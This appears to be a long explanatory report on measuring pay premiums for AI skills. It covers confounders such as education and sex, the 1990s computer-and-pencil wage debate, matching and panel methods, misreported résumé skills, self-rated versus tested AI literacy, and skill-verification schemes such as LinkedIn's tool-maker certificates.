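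Education, by contrast, makes the raw pay gap larger than the reward for AI skill. More than 95 percent of new heads of AI, AI directors and technical staff have at least a bachelor's degree, and graduates would earn part of that high pay even without AI skills.

Women are also under-represented in AI jobs. Their share is about 10 percentage points lower in AI roles than in other roles across 27 countries, according to Human Resources Director's *Women 'remain underrepresented' in AI roles despite jobs boom* (2026). The exception is data annotators, who label examples for AI systems to learn from. About half of them are women, and their median pay is $51,000, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026).

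Dorn and colleagues put the pay gap between male and female graduates at about 30 log points. If women's share is 10 percentage points lower among people with AI skills, then by the formula, leaving sex out of the regression adds 0.1 × 30, or 3 log points, to the premium. That is too little to explain the widest published AI pay gaps, but it is about as large as some adjusted premiums.

In *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*, Burleigh (2026) suggests that women could be missing out on $100,000 in salary. That figure is probably LinkedIn's raw salary gap between AI jobs and other jobs, which few women could close just by learning an AI skill.

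The best evidence on who has user-level AI skill comes from Denmark. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed about 18,000 workers in exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. They measured whether workers had used ChatGPT for work, not how well they used it. Within the same occupation, workers were about 0.7 percentage points less likely to have used it for each additional year of age. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it.

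ChatGPT users were younger than non-users but had earned slightly more in 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected their pay. Among people of similar age, experience and wealth and the same sex, those who earned 10 percent more were about 0.8 percentage points more likely to use it. Humlum and Vestergaard take this as a sign that higher achievers adopted the tool sooner. A simple comparison of pay would tend to understate the premium for using ChatGPT because users are younger, and to overstate it because they are more often men and high achievers. Researchers can adjust for age and sex, which most datasets record, but few datasets record achievement.

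### Whether to hold occupation and employer constant

Occupation is harder to control for than age or sex because learning a new skill can change a person's occupation. If a regression omits occupation, as Castaneda and colleagues' did, its estimate of the reward for AI skill includes the higher pay of some occupations. If it controls for occupation, the estimate excludes the pay a bookkeeper gains by learning AI skills and becoming a data analyst.

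When Krueger estimated how much more people earned if they used a computer at work, he doubted that he should control for occupation. Computer skills might help workers qualify for better-paid occupations, and he thought it made little sense to hold constant whether someone was a computer programmer. He reported results with and without the occupation control.

Holding occupation constant can make a real reward look like a penalty. In a hypothetical labour market, people can become analysts if they have either an AI skill or unusual talent, and everyone else works as a clerk. Talent also adds $5,000 to an analyst's pay.

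| Workers | AI skill | Unusual talent | Job | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yes | Yes | Analyst | $65,000 |
| 100 | Yes | No | Analyst | $60,000 |
| 100 | No | Yes | Analyst | $65,000 |
| 100 | No | No | Clerk | $40,000 |

People with the AI skill earn $62,500 on average, and people without it earn $52,500. Talent is equally common in both groups, so the skill raises pay by $10,000 on average. Among analysts, however, people with the skill earn $62,500 and people without it earn $65,000. The skill appears to lower analysts' pay by $2,500 because everyone who became an analyst without it had to be talented. No clerk has the skill, so a comparison among clerks can't correct this estimate.

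Controlling for employer raises the same problem as controlling for occupation, since a skill can also get someone a job at a firm that pays everyone well. One solution is to control for the occupation and employer people had before they learned the skill, so that a later move to a better job still counts towards the premium. *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007), a study of German computer users, gives the general rule that an ideal control affects both who has the skill and what they earn, and the skill cannot change it. Place of birth meets these conditions, unlike present occupation. Controlling for earlier jobs requires knowing when each person learned the skill, which a single copy of a profile rarely shows.

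### When the better job comes first

People can also learn an AI skill because they got a better job, which economists call reverse causation. A sales assistant promoted to regional manager might get a Microsoft Copilot licence and a two-day course with her new post, then add Copilot to her profile a month later. A regression of current pay on listed skills would attribute her whole raise to the skill. Controlling for age, education and experience doesn't help, because an assistant who matches her on all three but wasn't promoted still earns less.

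The Danish survey suggests that employers often decide who gets to learn. Among workers who believed ChatGPT could halve the time a task took but didn't intend to use it, 42 percent said they needed training and 36 percent said their employer restricted its use. Krueger saw something similar with computers when he surveyed US agencies that placed temporary secretaries. Of the agencies that answered, 62 percent trained secretaries on computers before placing them, and the agency nearly always paid.

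Pay records from before people had a skill can expose the problem, because a skill can't raise pay before anyone has it. In their later study, which runs to the end of 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbots. Among people alike in occupation, age, sex and experience, users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more, and other users about 4 percent more. Both gaps already existed in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. A survey taken only in 2024 would have shown what looked like a premium for chatbot use, even after adjustment, though chatbots had not caused it.

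### Computers, pencils and chairs

Economists had much the same argument about computers in the 1990s. Krueger (1993) used a large US government survey of households, in which the share of workers who used a computer at work rose from 24.6 percent in 1984 to 37.4 percent in 1989. The wage premium he estimated for these workers in 1989 shrank as he controlled for more factors, but it did not disappear.

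| Held constant | Computer premium, 1989 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% |
| Education, experience, sex, union membership and other personal factors | 20.6% |
| The same and 8 broad occupation groups | 17.6% |
| The same personal factors and 44 occupation groups | 13.9% |
| The same as the row above and 48 industries | 11.4% |

Employers might give computers to their most able workers, so Krueger checked in several ways whether ability explained why computer users earned more. People who used a computer only at work earned about 17.7 percent more than people who didn't use one at all, while people who used one only at home earned 7 percent more. He reasoned that the two figures should be similar if computer use were only a mark of ability. Secretaries who used computers earned 6 percent more than other secretaries in 1984 and 9 percent more in 1989. In a separate sample of young workers with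 only a high-school education, adding grades and test scores hardly changed the pay premium for computer use. He tentatively concluded that using a computer raised pay.

DiNardo and Pischke tested this conclusion in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1996, journal version 1997), using three German surveys of nearly 30,000 workers each. The surveys recorded many of the tools people used at work, so the researchers could run Krueger's regression for each tool in turn.

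| At work, the person | Approximate pay difference with personal factors held constant |
|---|---|
| Uses a computer | +11% to +17% |
| Uses a telephone | +12% to +14% |
| Uses a pen or pencil | +11% to +13% |
| Uses a calculator | +9% to +13% |
| Mostly sits down | +10% |
| Uses hand tools such as hammers | −10% |

People who sit down at work earn 10 percent more, but sitting doesn't make them more productive. Chairs and pencils go with office work, which pays better than manual work, and perhaps with abilities that the surveys didn't record. The computer premium could have the same cause. Controlling for very detailed occupations did not solve the problem, since users of the office tools still earned 4 to 7 percent more than other people in the same occupation.

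DiNardo and Pischke also questioned Krueger's checks. Using a computer at work might be a better sign of ability than using one at home. In Krueger's sample of young workers, people who used a video recorder at home earned 4 percent more, probably because better-paid people could afford one. Test scores were a poor control for ability in that sample, since higher scores went with slightly lower pay.

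The German survey of 1979 also asked whether people knew how to use computers. About two-thirds of those who did had no computer at work, yet they earned a similar premium. When the regression included knowledge, use and detailed occupation, the premium for use fell to zero and the premium for knowledge remained. Employers may have been paying for a scarce skill even where workers didn't use it. But people who had learned computing by 1979 were also probably unusually enterprising, and employers may have been paying for that. An AI entry in a skill list has the same ambiguity, because it records what people say they know rather than what they use.

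Spitz-Oener's study is the main reply. In the next German survey, from 1998/99, she found that pencil users still earned about 6 percent more before any controls, but the difference vanished once she controlled for personal characteristics and the kind of tasks people did. Computer users still earned about 8 percent more after all her controls, including 77 occupations. Her explanation, which she calls speculative, is that computers moved their users towards analysis and dealing with people, which employers pay for, while pencils did not.

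The computer premium may be partly real, but the disappearance of the pencil premium doesn't show how much of it is. By 1998/99, 92 percent of workers used a pencil, and pencil users were more often mechanics and nurses than before. Pencil use would therefore have stopped distinguishing office workers, and so lost its premium, whether or not computers raised pay. Calculators and sitting down also kept their premiums when Spitz-Oener included all the tools together, although no one has argued that sitting down changed the nature of work.

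### How far the parallel with AI holds

The parallel is close for user-level skill. Like the pencil in 1979, "ChatGPT" on a profile may indicate an office job, a generous employer or an enterprising person. The Danish gaps of 4 and 9 percent existed before the tool did, which shows that this can happen with chatbots.

Anyone with skill-list data can repeat the pencil test by replacing the AI entry with an ordinary one, such as "PowerPoint" or "public speaking", and running the same regression. If PowerPoint earns a similar premium, the AI premium probably reflects the kind of people who fill in their profiles or the kind of jobs they hold. Koll and colleagues' study of advertisements includes a similar test, and in its tightest comparison AI user skills earned no more than new skills unrelated to AI.

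The pencil objection is weaker for specialist skills, since few people would compare training a neural network with using a pencil. But a skill that takes years of difficult study is also more likely to be held by people who would have earned well without it, which strengthens the objection about hidden talent.

The computer debate also shows why an early result may not last. Spitz-Oener's estimates come from a time when computers had been spreading through offices for about two decades, while the Danish pay records cover only the first two years after ChatGPT's release. Averages can also hide gains and losses. Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt (2025) linked German job advertisements to official records for 2017 to 2023 and found that rising local demand for AI skills had no meaningful average effect on workers. However, workers with deep knowledge of their field gained, and others often lost.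 The study measured local demand, so it doesn't show whether the workers who gained had AI skills themselves.

### Matching people who look alike

Matching compares each person who lists an AI skill with an otherwise similar person who doesn't. In the invented company, the 700 long-serving people who list AI skills are matched with long-serving people who don't, and the 300 newcomers with newcomers who don't. The matched group's promotion rate is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 8, or 16.4 percent, the same as the rate for those who list AI skills, so the false gap disappears.

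Exact matches are scarce when people must share the same age, degree, occupation, city and employer. Researchers therefore often use these factors to estimate each person's probability of having the skill, called the propensity score, and match people with and without the skill whose scores are close. Spitz-Oener applied this method to computer use and reached the same overall conclusions as with her regressions.

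She also ran regressions with a separate premium for each kind of worker. Before she included occupation, the premium was 13.8 log points for people who used computers and 12.0 for the average worker, which suggests that the people who stood to gain most took up computers first. If the same is true of AI, the premium for people who already list an AI skill overstates what others would gain by learning it.

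Matching assumes that people who look the same in the data have the skill or lack it for reasons unrelated to their pay. *The effects of computers and acquired skills on earnings* (Fairlie and Bahr, 2018) compares matching with a randomised experiment. In 2006, the organisers gave free refurbished computers to 141 randomly chosen students out of 286 at a Californian community college. In a later survey, two-thirds of the respondents who had been given computers rated their computer skills highly, compared with half of the other respondents.

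State earnings records over about seven years showed no evidence that the computers raised pay. But in ordinary US survey data, people with a computer at home earned far more than people without one, even after matching. The experiment was small and its estimates were imprecise, so a modest gain is still possible. Many of the students may also have learned to use computers elsewhere. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust a large pay premium estimated by matching alone.

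### Following the same person

Comparing people's pay before and after they gain a skill removes the effect of every trait that stays the same, including talent and schooling that nobody recorded. This works only if nothing else relevant changed at the same time and employers kept paying the same amount for the old traits.

This approach cut the computer premium sharply in France. *New Technologies, Wages, and Worker Selection* (Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz, 1999) found that computer users earned 15 to 20 percent more than non-users, but that most of the gap existed before they had computers. The return to computer use itself was about 2 percent. An earlier version of the study, which allowed for errors in the data, put the maximum at 4 percent. *Computer Use and Earnings in Britain* also found a large premium when comparing different people and a small or insignificant one when following the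 same people over time. When the method allowed the premium to vary from person to person, however, some workers gained substantially.

Following the same people over time can understate a premium, as Spitz-Oener points out, because employers rarely cut pay. Suppose ten workers start using AI and each gets a 5 percent raise, while ten others stop using it and keep the raise they got for it earlier. A method that assumes stopping lowers pay by as much as starting raises it will average the 5 percent gain with a loss of zero and estimate a premium of 2.5 percent. Using only the people who start avoids this but leaves a smaller sample.

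It can also overstate the premium. If employers begin to pay more for talent just as talented people take up AI, those people's pay rises faster than other people's for a reason unrelated to AI. DiNardo and Pischke raised this problem for computers, since pay gaps between more and less skilled workers were then widening in several countries.

Humlum and Vestergaard had a milder form of this problem, because Danish chatbot users' pay was already growing slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT. Their yearly estimates adjust for that trend and rule out chatbot effects above 2 percent. Their monthly estimates, which don't adjust for it, rule out only effects above 3 percent. The adjustment assumes that users' pay would have continued to grow faster without chatbots.

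### Comparing colleagues

Comparing people at the same employer removes the effect of differences between rich and poor firms. The comparison is fair only if colleagues with and without the skill are otherwise alike, so it matters why some learned it and others didn't.

In the Danish survey of ChatGPT use, comparing colleagues reduced the differences between users and non-users but did not remove them. Among people in the same occupation and workplace, and with similar tasks, women were 12 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT, compared with 14 points before Humlum and Vestergaard accounted for workplace and tasks. Higher earners were still more likely to use it, though the link was only a little over half as strong as before.

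Benefits can also spread to colleagues who don't have the skill. Krueger noted that a secretary's computer might affect the boss's pay, which his estimates did not include. If one analyst automates a report and her whole team gets a bonus for it, a comparison within the team shows no reward. Such spillovers don't seem to have been widespread in Denmark, where the pay of non-users in workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed much as it did for non-users elsewhere.

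A variation on this method compares workers by their employer's chatbot policy instead of their own choice to use chatbots. Firms that encourage chatbots have more users, and individual workers usually have little say in the policy. Humlum and Vestergaard repeated their analysis using only the differences in chatbot use that came from these policies and again found no effect on earnings. The method assumes that pay at firms that encourage chatbots would otherwise have grown at the same rate as pay at firms that don't. This is plausible, but it would be wrong if fast-growing firms were the most likely to encourage chatbots.

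### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

When none of these methods is available, researchers can still calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result. To produce LinkedIn's 78 percent hiring gap by itself, a yes-or-no trait would have to be at least 1.78 times as common among members who list AI literacy skills as among other members, and it would have to make people at least 1.78 times as likely to start a new job.

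Job hunting could easily meet both conditions. For example, 20 percent of job hunters and 4 percent of people who aren't job hunting might start a new job in a given period. If 55 percent of the members who list AI skills are job hunting, compared with 20 percent of other members, the two groups' hiring rates are 12.8 and 7.2 percent. The first rate is 78 percent higher than the second, even though the skill has no effect in this example.

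For pay, researchers often use the recorded factors as a guide to the hidden ones. If adding education and occupation shrinks a premium a lot, other factors might shrink it further. A widely used version by the economist Emily Oster assumes that hidden factors are as strongly related to the skill as the recorded ones are. Its simplest form is

remaining premium = b₂ − (b₁ − b₂) × (R_max − R₂) / (R₂ − R₁)

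b₁ is the premium when the regression includes no other factors, and b₂ is the premium when it includes the recorded factors. R₁ and R₂ are the shares of the variation in pay that the two regressions explain. R_max is the share that a regression could explain if it also included the hidden factors, and the researcher has to assume its value.

Krueger's 1989 premium was 32.5 log points in a regression that explained 8.2 percent of the variation in pay. Adding controls for personal factors and broad occupation groups cut the premium to 16.2 log points and raised the explained share (R₂) to 48.6 percent. A common rule of thumb sets R_max at 1.3 times R₂, or about 63 percent. The remaining premium is then 16.2 − 16.3 × 14.6 / 40.4, or about 10 log points. If R_max is 89 percent, the remaining premium is zero.

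The rule of thumb may well overstate the skill's effect on pay. It leaves American computer users with a premium of about 10 percent, whereas following the same workers over time in France left 2 percent. The countries differ, but ability and other traits that no survey recorded probably explain more of computer users' higher pay than the rule allows for.

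## Checking listed skills against tested ability

Matching workers, following the same person over time and comparing colleagues all correct for differences between people who list a skill and people who don't, but not for people who list a skill they lack or leave out one they have. Counting such people requires testing them. Researchers have done this for programming skills on résumés, but for AI skills they have mostly compared test scores with self-ratings from questionnaires.

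### An interview that tested three entries

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform that uses an AI program to interview applicants. In one, they advertised a job for a junior engineer to build the visible parts of websites. The job required React, JavaScript and CSS, three standard tools for that work. They invited 25,536 randomly chosen applicants to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview that included a short coding task. The program asked about each skill, followed up on the answers and graded the applicant on each as "not familiar", "junior", "mid-level" or "senior".

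About 6,400 applicants completed the interview. The researchers counted a skill as misreported if an applicant listed it on their résumé but got the lowest grade, which meant answering none of the questions about it correctly. By this measure, 21.3 percent had misreported at least one of the three skills, 12.4 percent at least two, and 7.5 percent all three. A separate audit of 720 past candidates for a range of jobs found rates of 21.6, 10.4 and 5.2 percent.

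The 21 percent is a share of people, not the chance that a given entry is false. The three shares add up to 0.41 misreported skills per person. If everyone had listed all three skills, about 14 percent of the entries would be false, and more if some applicants had left a skill off their résumés.

A senior developer with no ties to micro1 checked the grades by reading the transcripts of 60 interviews without seeing the program's results. The developer's judgment of whether the applicant had shown any proficiency matched the program's in 173 of 180 cases, or 96.1 percent. In the other seven, the developer found no proficiency where the program had recorded some, so the program was, if anything, lenient. This agreement shows that the program grades much as an expert would, but because both grades came from the same transcripts, it doesn't show that the interview brings out everything an applicant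 can do. An applicant who last used CSS three years ago, or who freezes when a machine asks the questions, could get the lowest grade and still be able to do the job after a week's practice.

Younger and less experienced applicants misreported skills more often, as did those whose résumés matched the job less closely. Men and women differed little. This suggests that false entries are most common among people who would earn less than average anyway, which matters for pay studies.

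The 21 percent misreporting rate may not hold for all applicants, because only a quarter of those invited completed the interview, and people who had exaggerated had a good reason to skip it. The rate among everyone invited would be 5 percent if nobody who skipped it had misreported a skill, and 80 percent if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range is hard to narrow much with the data, because education, experience, age, gender and résumé score together explain less than 1 percent of the variation in who dropped out.

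Two of the four authors, Ali Ansari and Nima Yazdani, work for micro1, which benefits if employers distrust résumés. The skills are ordinary programming skills rather than AI skills. An interviewer can ask a question about JavaScript that has a right answer, but it is much less clear what someone who lists "ChatGPT" ought to know.

The interview grades seem to carry information that résumés lack. In their other experiment, Aka and colleagues randomly chose which of 1,108 applicants who had completed the interview would have their reports shown to recruiters. Hiring managers who knew nothing about the experiment then interviewed the candidates the recruiters shortlisted. Of those shortlisted with the reports, 46 percent passed, compared with 29 percent of those shortlisted from résumés alone. With only 140 finalists, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage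 points. The researchers did not observe job performance, so they showed only that the AI interview predicted success in another interview.

Résumés seem to be more informative for experienced people. Using the platform's past data, the researchers predicted who would pass the final interview and checked how often the prediction ranked a person who passed above one who failed. For junior jobs, it did so 62 percent of the time without the interview grades and 79 percent with them. For other jobs, the figures were 78 and 86 percent.

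### Self-rated and tested AI literacy

Most studies of AI skills among ordinary workers and students use questionnaires, in which people typically rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks". Tests use questions with right answers. In one example, people choose which of four classroom tasks calls for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied (the answer is brainstorming).

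In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) reviewed studies that gave the same people a self-rating questionnaire and a test. Verí pooled three results, one from Koch and colleagues and two from Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, and got a correlation of 0.055, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.16. A correlation of 0 would mean that self-ratings and test scores are unrelated, and 1 would mean that they rise together perfectly. If ratings and scores both follow a bell curve, people who rate themselves above average have about a 52 percent chance of scoring above average, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

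Two other studies add less precise evidence. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares several parts of a questionnaire with several parts of a test. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) reports a negative correlation among students, but it was not statistically significant. Judging by the p-value, only about a dozen students took part.

| Study | People | Correlation between self-rating and test |
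|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues (2024) | 120 German-speaking adults | 0.21 |
| Markus and colleagues (2025), 51 questions | 514 German-speaking adults | 0.04 |
| Markus and colleagues (2026), 12 questions | 2,131 German-speaking adults | 0.05 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 288 Taiwanese teachers | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* | About a dozen students | −0.39 |

The three German figures are not independent, because they come from one research programme that used versions of the same questionnaire. Verí also points out that the correlation and the p-value in the largest study don't match. That study accounts for 77 percent of the weight in the pooled figure. Without it, the pooled correlation is 0.11, still low.

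A poor test could also produce low correlations. In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), which introduced the 51-question test, scores had a correlation of 0.58 with another test of AI knowledge and 0.42 with a short technical quiz. The test therefore measures something related to AI knowledge, though perhaps not what employers need. Random error in the test and the questionnaire doesn't explain the weak correlation. The standard correction for this error, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (0.83 and 0.77), raises it only from 0.04 to 0.05.

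A better objection is that the questionnaires and the tests may cover different things. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by building both around the same four topics: concepts, use, evaluation and ethics. The highest correlation, 0.24, was between teachers' self-rated and tested understanding of AI concepts. The correlation between self-rated use and tested practical use was only 0.10.

### Do people overrate themselves?

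A low correlation doesn't show whether people overrate their skills. If everyone overrated themselves by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect. Zhang and colleagues sorted the teachers into groups by their answers and found 43 who rated themselves high but scored lower, 59 who rated themselves low but scored about average, and 186 whose ratings and scores roughly agreed. So underrating was at least as common as overrating. But the study measured each teacher's ratings and scores relative to those of the other teachers, so the groups can't show whether teachers as a whole overrate themselves.

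The researchers analysed teachers with and without earlier AI literacy training separately and found overrating only in the trained group. A course may build confidence faster than knowledge, or confident teachers may be more likely to take one. Either would be a problem for skill lists, since someone who has just finished a course is likely to add "AI" to their profile.

Measuring overconfidence directly requires people to estimate their score on the same scale as the test. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes an experiment in which 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* adds that people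 with greater technical understanding of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. Participants rated that understanding themselves in a questionnaire, so the finding is about people who think they understand AI well.

Researchers sometimes measure overconfidence by subtracting each person's test score from their self-rating. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) warns against this because the result depends directly on the test score. Someone who scores low because of a bad day looks overconfident, and someone who scores high through lucky guesses looks modest. Low scorers would appear to overrate themselves most even if confidence had nothing to do with ability.

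### How good are the tests?

Calling a score "tested skill" assumes that the test measures the skill. Objective tests are fairly new in this field. A 2024 review found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of them based on performance, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026).

GLAT, a set of 20 multiple-choice questions about generative AI, is the best-supported test of user-level skill. Verí reports that GLAT scores predicted how well 83 people did on tasks with AI support, while their ratings of their own ChatGPT ability did not. The Debrief's *AI Literacy* reports that the tasks were to analyse complex data with AI, and that nearly all participants had claimed some proficiency with chatbots. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' ratings of their own generative AI skills did not predict how well they did on a science task.

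Zhang and colleagues point out that some GLAT questions test technical terms such as tokenization, the splitting of text into the units a language model processes. A teacher could use AI very well without knowing the word. Questions about realistic work may be a better test. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) compared a knowledge test with questions based on job scenarios in a US Navy robotics training programme. The scenario questions sometimes predicted performance on applied tasks better, but the knowledge test was better at predicting how well people explained their choices.

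When a test lets people use AI, the AI may do most of the work. Someone who pastes the task into a chatbot and submits the answer could score as well as someone who checks and improves it. *Measuring the Human Contribution* notes that researchers have not screened their tasks for this problem, and that AI alone does well on many of them. The paper also found no published validation of commercial coding tests that allow an AI assistant. Verí found no validated test that covers all the skills a person needs to supervise AI agents, such as limiting their access, recovering from their errors and checking their work independently.

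Specialist skill is easier to test because a tester can ask a candidate to build something and see whether it works, although AI assistants make this less conclusive too. Most tests of user-level skill so far measure knowledge about AI, so a low score can be a reason to doubt a listed skill, but it doesn't prove that the person uses AI badly.

### What wrong entries do to a pay premium

Misclassification means counting people as skilled who are not, or the reverse. Like differences in reporting habits, it can make a pay premium look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 workers have an AI skill and 800 of them list it. Of the 9,000 who lack it, only 5 percent, or 450, list it anyway. Skilled workers earn $55,000 and everyone else earns $50,000, so the true premium is 10 percent.

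| Workers | Number | Pay | Pay if the false listers are ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the skill and list it | 800 | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| Lack the skill but list it | 450 | $50,000 | $57,500 |
| Have the skill but don't list it | 200 | $55,000 | $55,000 |
| Lack the skill and don't list it | 8,550 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Only 800 of the 1,250 people who list the skill (64 percent) have it. In the first pay column, the people who list it average $53,200 and everyone else averages $50,114. The measured premium is 6.2 percent, although the true premium is 10 percent.

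In the second pay column, the 450 people who list the skill without having it earn 15 percent more than other unskilled workers because they are ambitious. Everyone who lists the skill now averages $55,900, and the measured premium is about 11.5 percent, even though the skill itself still raises pay by only 10 percent.

A short formula shows where both results come from:

measured premium ≈ true premium × (p₁ − p₀) + f × m

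Here p₁ is the share of listers who have the skill, p₀ is the share of non-listers who have it, f is the share of listers who lack it, and m is how much more those false listers earn than other unskilled workers. In the example, the first part is 10 × (0.64 − 0.023), or 6.2 percent, and the second adds 0.36 × 15, or 5.4 percentage points. If m were about 11 percent, the two errors would cancel out and the measured premium would be correct.

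Aka and colleagues' results suggest that m could also be negative, because the applicants who misreported skills were younger and less experienced. If the 450 earned 10 percent less than other unskilled workers, the measured premium would fall to 2.6 percent. Controlling for age and experience would remove some of this error.

As with false keyword matches, false entries distort the measured premium most when a skill is rare. If only 100 of the 10,000 workers had the skill, and skilled and unskilled workers listed it at the same rates as before, 80 skilled workers and 495 unskilled ones would list it. Only 14 percent of the listers would have the skill, and a true premium of 10 percent would appear as 1.4 percent. This could be a serious problem for specialist AI skills, although people may be less willing to claim falsely that they can train neural networks than that they can use ChatGPT.

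The example also optimistically assumes a correlation of 0.68 between listing the skill and having it, far higher than the correlations between self-ratings and tests. If it were as low as Verí's 0.055, with the same numbers of listers and skilled workers, a true premium of 10 percent would appear as about half a percent. The real correlation is probably higher than 0.055, because listing a skill where colleagues can see it is a more concrete claim than ticking a box on a questionnaire. But if it were that low, a pay gap of 20 or 30 percent between people who list AI and people who don't could hardly be a reward for AI ability.

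Testing a small random sample helps, but researchers have to use the results carefully. Suppose the tests show that 64 percent of listers and 2.3 percent of non-listers have the skill. A common correction divides the measured premium by the difference between these shares, 0.617. This turns the 6.2 percent premium back into 10 percent, but it turns the 11.5 percent premium into nearly 19 percent, because the correction assumes that false listers earn the same as other unskilled people. A better method is to compare the pay of tested people directly, using the test result instead of the list. The sample has to be fairly large, since testing 300 non-listers would find only about seven with the skill.

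### Pay and tested digital skills

No large study has linked tested AI skills to pay, but one has done so for older digital skills. Falck, Heimisch-Roecker and Wiederhold (2020), in *Returns to ICT Skills*, used the OECD's adult skills survey, which tested people in 2011 and 2012. They distrusted self-reported computer skills because the questions offer only a few crude answers, such as "moderate" or "advanced". People may also exaggerate, and they can't rate themselves accurately without knowing how skilled everyone else is.

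The test gave people practical problems to solve with a web browser, e-mail, a word processor or a spreadsheet. In one, they had to manage meeting-room requests in a booking system and send e-mails declining those that didn't fit. The sample included 53,879 workers in 19 countries. The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread, was 41 points on a 500-point scale.

In a plain regression, workers with test scores one standard deviation higher earned roughly 12 log points more. Some of that could reflect general ability or better jobs that teach computer skills, so Falck and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that changes people's skills but affects their pay in no other way. They used the extent of each country's telephone network in 1996. Early broadband ran over telephone lines, so countries with more of them generally got fast internet sooner. This made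 the most difference to people who were 35 to 44 when tested, because they had started work or university just as the internet was spreading. Older people benefited less, and younger people were still children then.

The researchers first measured how much better the 35-to-44 group did on the test, relative to other ages, in countries with more telephone lines. They then checked whether this group also earned more, relative to other ages, in those countries. Dividing the extra pay by the extra skill gives the return to the skill. Because the method compares age groups within each country, the result is not distorted by rich countries having both more telephone lines and higher wages.

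The estimated gain in pay was 23.6 log points, or about 27 percent, per standard deviation of test score. The average American and the average Japanese worker differed by only 14 points on the test, and closing that gap would raise pay by about 8 percent, roughly as much as an extra year of schooling.

The instrumental-variable estimate is about twice the plain one, partly because even a professionally designed test contains error, since people have bad days and guess. Correcting for this error raised the plain estimate by 50 to 70 percent. Untested skill lists presumably contain more error. The other likely reason for the gap is that people whose skills improved through early broadband gained more from them than the average worker would.

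The researchers roughly estimate that about two-thirds of the gain came from people moving into occupations with more analysis and problem-solving. A regression that held occupation constant would therefore miss most of the gain. This may be one reason the French study of computer use found a return of only about 2 percent. That study also measured whether people used a computer, not how well they used it.

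The method fails if something else helped the same age group in the same countries. Falck and colleagues checked the result with a different instrument within western Germany, where homes more than 4,200 metres from a telephone exchange couldn't get early broadband. This gave a somewhat larger return, but only 13 of the 204 municipalities in that sample were beyond the limit, so the check relies on few places.

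The study is good evidence that real digital skill can raise pay, which the pencil comparison had left in doubt. It is weaker evidence about AI. The test took place a decade before ChatGPT, and its scores had a 0.78 correlation with literacy scores, so people who did well at the computer tasks were mostly good readers too. The survey's second round includes a question on how well people think they did on the tests, but none about AI.

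### Endorsements, certificates and usage records

Platforms have tried several ways to make skill lists more credible. The oldest on LinkedIn is the endorsement, in which another member vouches for a skill. Endorsing takes only a click, and the endorser may not have seen the person's work. In the study of gaps between jobs, endorsed skills were associated with a smaller reduction in the gap than self-added skills, so the study gives no evidence that endorsements identify better workers.

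A certificate can mean that the holder attended a course or passed an exam, and its title often doesn't make clear which. Attending shows interest and some effort, while passing an exam shows knowledge on the day, provided that the holder had no help. That is harder to ensure now that chatbots can answer most multiple-choice questions. GLAT comes closest to showing that an exam score predicts performance with AI, but that result came from 83 people doing set tasks, and GLAT is a research tool, not a certificate that workers can show employers. Experiments with résumés can separately test whether recruiters value certificates.

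In January 2026, LinkedIn began to verify skills through the companies that make AI tools. Lichtenberg (2026), in *LinkedIn knows your CV and degree are becoming irrelevant*, reports that the first partners included Descript, Lovable, Relay.app and Replit. Each company uses AI, rather than an exam, to assess how a person uses its product, based on usage patterns, what they produce or proficiency shown within the tool. It issues a certificate that the person can add to their profile and that updates as their skills improve.

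This verifies more than a typed entry does, since someone who has never opened Replit can't get the certificate. But frequent use is not the same as skill, as with the Danish chatbot users. A person who needs 30 attempts to get a working web page may leave a longer record than one who needs two. Lovable and Replit can also build software from a written description, so a good result may come more from the tool than from the user. The companies that issue the certificates also benefit when people use their products more. Workers whose employers pay for the tool can qualify more easily.

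Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn adds more digital skills visibility*, reports that LinkedIn added more than a dozen products to the scheme in June, including the freelance marketplace Fiverr and the social media tool Buffer, so a verified skill on LinkedIn is not necessarily an AI skill. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the kind of tools that many people list as AI literacy skills, are not among the January partners that Lichtenberg names or the June additions. Neither Lichtenberg nor Hutchinson mentions evidence that people with the certificates do better work.

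| Check | What it verifies | Evidence that it predicts performance |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Another member vouched for the skill | None on job performance |
| Course certificate | Attendance, or knowledge if there was an exam | GLAT scores predicted results on set tasks, but GLAT is not a certificate |
| Tool maker's certificate | How the person used one product | None reported |
| AI interview | Answers to questions and a short coding task | Predicted passing a later interview, not job performance |

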